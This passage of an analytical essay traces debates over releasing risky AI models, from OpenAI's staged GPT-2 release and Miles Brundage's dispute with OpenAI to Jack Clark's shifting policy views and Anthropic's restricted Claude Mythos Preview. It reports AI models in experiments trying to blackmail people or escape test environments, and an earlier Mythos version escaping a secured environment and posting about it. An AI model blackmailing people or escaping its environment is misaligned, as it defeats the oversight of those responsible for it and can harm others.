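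### The effect on publication norms

OpenAI had more visible success in getting people to discuss how to publish risky research. It held a discussion on the subject with the Partnership on AI in March 2019 and began a joint project on publication norms in June. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had been "a useful experiment" and had shown how many subtle decisions such publications involve. He was not a disinterested judge, because OpenAI was a member of the Partnership.

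Some developers besides the GROVER team also changed what they released. Hugging Face, a language software company, kept its large GPT-2-based model private when it published a chatbot demonstration. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. In OpenAI's account of 2019, more groups followed its example than defied it by publishing a full-size model. This is some evidence against Clark's view that the main effect was a counterreaction, though OpenAI chose which cases to mention and wanted to show that coordination was possible.

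The same examples can also count against the decision. EFF had warned in February that private labs would cite it to justify publishing less, and two of the imitators were companies. Whether they were being responsible or merely secretive depends on how dangerous the models were, and OpenAI had found little sign that anyone was misusing GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, welcomed the attempt at a gradual release but asked "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen thought the precedent might prove more useful than the delay itself, which seems about right for 2019.

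OpenAI also learned that cautious publication takes a lot of work. Each partnership required long negotiations over a legal agreement, and the lab concluded that no single arrangement would suit everyone, though it still published a template. It had trouble finding out how far other labs had got with their replications, and recommended better communication between organisations. Gokaslan and colleagues, in turn, said they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers about details of the model, without success. By November, however, OpenAI was thanking Gokaslan, Cohen and Leahy for their comments on its report. OpenAI would not have learned these practical lessons from an immediate open release, but it could have learned many of them by practising on a model it had already published.

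### Brundage's dispute with OpenAI

In March 2025, OpenAI gave a new explanation for its caution over GPT-2. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture artificial general intelligence arriving in a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing systems. If progress came in jumps, developers could only prepare by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and favoured "iterative deployment", in which a company releases systems, watches how people use them, and improves its safety measures in response.

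Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes posts in which he wrote that the release of GPT-2 "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and many security experts had thanked the team for its caution. He said no part of the decision rested on the idea of a sudden jump.

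The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI expected scaling to produce stronger models, as Clark also recalled in 2024, and this is an argument from gradual progress. OpenAI's account is right that Clark defended the release in August 2019 as practice for handling far more powerful AI. But a lab can want such practice whether it expects sudden or gradual progress, so his remark does not show that the team expected a jump.

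Brundage went too far in calling the release completely consistent with iterative deployment. OpenAI had no published plan for staged release in February. Staged release also differs from iterative deployment because OpenAI can change or withdraw a product that runs on its own computers, but it could not take back GPT-2's weights once people had downloaded them. OpenAI therefore had a stronger reason to wait between stages in 2019 than it has with a chatbot.

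Brundage was more concerned about the lesson OpenAI would draw. He thought the company was setting up a burden of proof under which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern, and would otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the GPT-2 decision had been a mistake, but thought that people who remembered only that OpenAI had looked silly, without understanding exactly what it got wrong, would be in serious trouble.

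Clark and Brundage broadly agree about why OpenAI was cautious but judge the caution differently. Clark stressed the missing experiments and the later replications, whereas Brundage emphasised what the team could reasonably do while it was still unsure of the danger. The absence of serious misuse in 2019 does not show that the caution was mistaken, because a precaution can be sensible even when the danger turns out to be small. The harm done by a precaution also matters, and withholding GPT-2 slowed outside research and perhaps led to some extra replications. The lack of strong evidence would have been a serious objection to the February decision, when OpenAI had published little more than selected samples, but a weaker objection to a delay of a few months to run the missing experiments.

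## The lessons Clark drew and the release decisions that followed

In 2020, his last year at OpenAI, Clark said in a Weights & Biases podcast interview, *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, that he would still release a model like GPT-2 in stages. But he would first do more research on its biases and possible misuses, so that people knew what was coming.

He also said the team had made "a classic error". People who build a technology can picture its next few generations as clearly as the current one, and OpenAI's worries about misuse had really been about models later than GPT-2. This diagnosis is more specific than the one he gave in 2024, when he blamed poor forecasting in general and the team's excitement over something new. It also exposes a weakness in the scaling argument, because the curves gave OpenAI good reason to expect more dangerous successors and prepare for them,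 but only a weak reason to withhold GPT-2.

Clark thought labs would have to stop putting all AI research online at once within a few years, because some of it would be "frankly too capable". He expected that by 2025 cloud providers and governments would have to work out together which capabilities everyone could have. He suggested that a lab could also control the services through which people used a model.

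By early 2023 Clark was complaining about the opposite problem. Willison's *4 items tagged “jackclark”* reproduces a passage in which Clark wrote that corporations were building incredible systems and then deciding that the questions they raised were too risky to tackle. The future had arrived, he wrote, but "it's locked up in a datacenter", where small groups of people experimented with it. That March, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, he made the point that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, so nobody knew the full extent of its plausible misuses. Clark had described a dilemma, because keeping a model private stops the public from learning what it can do, while releasing it lets people discover some harmful uses by trying them.

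### The policy conclusions of 2024

In the 2024 essay, Clark applied the lessons of GPT-2 mainly to government policy. He thought much of that year's debate rested on the same precautionary principle as OpenAI's 2019 decision, and he wondered whether people, including himself, were repeating the mistake.

Because the GPT-2 team had misjudged both the timing and the severity of misuse, Clark mainly advised people working on AI policy to campaign for a couple of ideas that are "robustly good in all futures". He thought this far better than betting confidently on policies designed for one particular future.

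He was also worried about power. The more a proposal focuses on risk, he argued, the more authority it tends to give a regulator, and governments rarely hand authority back. "Policy is a ratchet," he wrote, so whatever power people give governments today is the least those governments will have in future. He therefore found himself increasingly at odds with proposals for:

- licences to develop AI systems
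- rules that would make large open-source models harder and more expensive to deploy
- a worldwide shutdown of AI development for some period
- new government bodies that put compliance barriers in the way of deployment, for which he took the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its apparent chilling effect on reactor building, as a warning.

He granted that these ideas had some merit, but he thought people who expected AI to destroy humanity could feel that the danger justified any measure, and so fail to notice how unpopular their measures were. He was applying to law the lesson about counterreaction that he had drawn from withholding GPT-2.

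Clark overstated the ratchet argument when he guaranteed that nobody would be able to take such powers back. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. That power was easy to remove because it rested on an order rather than a law, but governments do sometimes give up control. Waiting also has risks, because a government that first acts during a crisis may take more power than one that legislated calmly beforehand.

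Clark still felt sure of one policy from the 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI had asked governments to monitor AI's capabilities, spread and social effects. He had since lobbied for more money for NIST, the US standards agency, and for outside organisations to test AI systems. He reasoned that many disputes over AI policy stem from different assumptions about how fast particular capabilities will improve, and that better measurements would help whoever turned out to be right. Monitoring fits his test well because it is useful whether AI progress stalls or speeds up. But a monitoring agency is also a new bureaucracy, and legislators could later give it more power.

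Clark ended with a large exception to his warning. If AI kept improving with scale as he and his colleagues expected, he wrote, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions". He doubted that anyone had properly calculated how much liberty would be lost if the forecasts were right, or how much opportunity would be lost if they were wrong. He did not say what evidence would justify such action, which is a hard question for anyone who accepts both the warning and the exception.

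### From doubting a pause to wanting a brake

Ten months later, in *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) returned to the gap between people who fear AI and the officials they try to persuade. He imagined a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a war, inflation and several terrorist plots when an earnest young person with a PhD announces that something like a god will arrive in two years and may kill everyone. He wrote that people with such views often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound".

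He then listed the policymaker's options and the drawbacks of each. Export controls anger a very large industry and add to geopolitical tension. Voluntary commitments require negotiating with companies that have more staff and better information, and invite accusations that industry has captured the government. New laws use up a great deal of political capital. Even his favourite policy, giving governments more ability to understand AI, takes people or money from something else. If everything works, the policymaker has averted or delayed a catastrophe that most people never knew about. Clark said he was not trying to excuse policymakers or criticise those who believe in superintelligence, and he did not say the fears were wrong.

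His position on slowing AI down moved further in 2026. In an Oxford lecture that he published in his newsletter, *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) said it would probably be good to slow the technology "elegantly", if that were possible, to give people time to deal with it. Without a coordinated global slowdown, however, he expected companies and countries to go on competing at breakneck speed. He thought that an AI system capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning it could develop its own successor, could arrive within two years.

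Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro argued more fully in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Several well-resourced labs in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They expected Anthropic to join such a pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. They thought a pause by one lab would achieve much less, since it would mostly change which company led.

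Two weeks later, Clark put the idea more simply on the BBC's The Interview, in *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026). He said that the AI industry had a gas pedal and no brake, and that "we want to build that brake pedal". According to MyJoyOnline, he also told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the world would eventually need new regulations to be confident in AI systems.

This is his clearest change since 2024, when he listed a worldwide shutdown among the ideas he disagreed with. The two positions are compatible in principle, because someone can want the ability to stop AI development without wanting to stop it now. On 17 June he described what might justify stopping, according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, a transcript of the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots. In laboratory experiments, AI models have occasionally tried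 to blackmail someone or escape their test environment. Clark said the world would need to be able to stop if such behaviour became a hundred times more common with every new system, but added that this had not happened.

His change of mind also follows from the exception in his 2024 essay. He told Odd Lots that he had not expected AI to have "functionally automated all of coding by now". When he returned from paternity leave in February 2026, he found that some colleagues no longer wrote any code. Favaro and Clark reported that Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. They also described a test in which Claude models rewrote a small AI training program to make it run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The best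 model reached about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026.

Those figures are good evidence that AI is speeding up parts of its own development, and far more evidence than OpenAI offered for its fears in February 2019. They do not show that people will lose control of the result, which is the claim critics dispute. The Internet Governance Project (IGP) at Georgia Tech answered the proposal within days in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). It had already published research challenging the claim that recursive self-improvement will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Clark had argued with an IGP essay in the same 2024 newsletter issue as his reassessment of GPT-2. He wrote there that people were worried about AI systems improving themselves at machine speed and that nothing about the technology ruled it out. The fear was not new to him in 2026, but he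 thought the prospect was closer and that there was more to measure.

His ratchet argument still applies to a pause. Somebody would need unusually broad power to inspect data centres in rival countries and decide when the pause should start and end. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a credible pause must specify who adjudicates, but did not propose anyone. They also noted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

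Clark still supports monitoring but would now make more of it compulsory. He told Odd Lots that the law should eventually require AI companies to disclose the results of their system tests. When a host asked whether he would support a legal requirement for outside testers to sign off on new models, he said Anthropic had recently proposed "something along those lines", with third-party tests of national-security and other properties. He did not say whether a failed test should block a release. If it did, the scheme would be close to the licensing he had doubted in 2024.

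The US government had meanwhile gone further without a new law. It had just forced Anthropic to block foreign access to its two leading models, as Odd Lots noted in its episode description, and the hosts did not know when Americans would be able to use them. Clark called for "something more subtle and technocratic", perhaps including identity checks for customers who want the most powerful biological models.

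Clark also still fears overreaction. He told Odd Lots that his main concern was that people might mishandle AI so badly that they lost most of its benefits, not extinction. He thinks people mishandled nuclear power in this way. In August, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 468* on 23 policies for automated AI research that the think tank IFP had labelled "low-regret", a description close to his own 2024 test.

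Clark has said little about GPT-2 in these later statements. On Odd Lots it came up only as a reminder of how long ago 2019 was, so the 2024 essay remains his main account of the decision.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In the years after GPT-2, AI companies mostly stopped arguing about whether to withhold models and tried to make them safe enough to release. They tested models for dangerous abilities, trained them to refuse harmful requests and published the results, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a service it controlled, while Meta published the weights of its LLaMA models.

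In April 2026, Anthropic again withheld a new model from general release, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to defensive security work by selected partners. The 11 named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access to check important software for flaws. Anthropic planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model before making systems like Mythos widely available.

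Anthropic gave specific reasons. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. In a test on the Firefox browser, it wrote 181 working exploits, while its predecessor wrote two in several hundred attempts. During internal use, an earlier version had escaped a secured test environment and posted details of its escape on public websites. Anthropic said such behaviour was rarer in the final version than in previous models.

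In June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Deceptive text at scale | Attacks on software |
| Evidence at the announcement | Selected samples and a generator of fake reviews | Thousands of vulnerabilities and tests of working exploits |
| Early access | Four research partners | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations |
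| Time until public release | Nine months for the full model | About two months, with safeguards |
| What the public got | Weights to download | Paid access to a model Anthropic controls |

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Clark and Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had all co-written the GPT-2 announcement, of using the same tactic for seven years: "scare, hype, release". He wrote that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement, and that two months later the world had not ended and the model was on sale.

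Marcus describes the sequence correctly, and his suspicion about money is reasonable, but the sequence does not show the motive, because a lab that honestly wanted to delay a dangerous model until it had safeguards would follow the same one. The Decoder's main reply to this kind of charge is that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, offered concrete findings. It quotes Simon Willison, who agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" but thought the caution was probably warranted this time.

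### Clark's tests applied to Mythos

The lessons in Clark's 2024 essay offer another way to compare the two decisions, though he did not write them with Mythos in mind and the comparison is not his. Anthropic made the April decision as a company, so that decision is poor evidence of Clark's personal views.

Clark's complaint about GPT-2 was that strong claims need strong evidence, and Anthropic did much better at providing it. Most of the figures were its own, but other people can check and fix flaws in widely used software. Programmers outside the company had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had recently stopped being obvious rubbish and had "switched" the world. He was describing AI tools in general, so his experience makes Anthropic's claims more plausible but doesn't confirm them.

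One of the main objections from 2019 also does not apply to Mythos, because the danger is different. EFF had rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure because no vendor could patch fake text. The comparison fits Mythos almost exactly, since early access let partners look for flaws in their own products before the public had the same tool.

The GPT-2 forecast was weakest on timing, since OpenAI had been thinking about later models, whereas Anthropic was worried about what Mythos Preview could already do. The day before the announcement, Clark wrote in his newsletter that AI which finds vulnerabilities for defenders "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes". His lesson about simple interfaces also supports this concern. GPT-2 took skill and patience to misuse, but Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found flaws and built an exploit without human help, which would make an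 unskilled person a capable attacker.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic was right about how severe the danger was. Only selected organisations had the model during the two quiet months that Marcus treats as evidence that the panic was misplaced. People would expect to see little harm whether the danger had been exaggerated or the restrictions had worked.

Clark's warning about counterreaction is also difficult to test. Marcus's scorn closely resembles the reaction to GPT-2, but Clark was concerned about a rush to build and release rival models. In 2019 two students could set out to copy GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld it. In 2026 Anthropic's rivals were already competing to build the strongest model, so if another company released something similar, it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic's caution had provoked the release. The American government's order in June was a different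 kind of reaction, because it restricted access further.

Clark's strongest argument against controlling GPT-2 was that costs were falling. In his Odd Lots interview, he accepted that this argument also applied to Anthropic's own products. "These models aren't special," he said, and other companies would soon have the same capabilities. He estimated that China was six to twelve months behind, probably closer to twelve. Anthropic's lead over American rivals may have been even shorter, since Willison had already noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a strong reputation for finding security flaws.

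A lead of a few months helps if defenders can use it, and here they had vulnerabilities to patch. Favaro and Clark wrote that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks, so many that the difficulty had shifted from finding them to patching them fast enough. They published this in June, the same month Anthropic released the safeguarded version to everyone. If patching was still the slow step, two months was probably too short for the partners to finish, and public safety then depended on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked.
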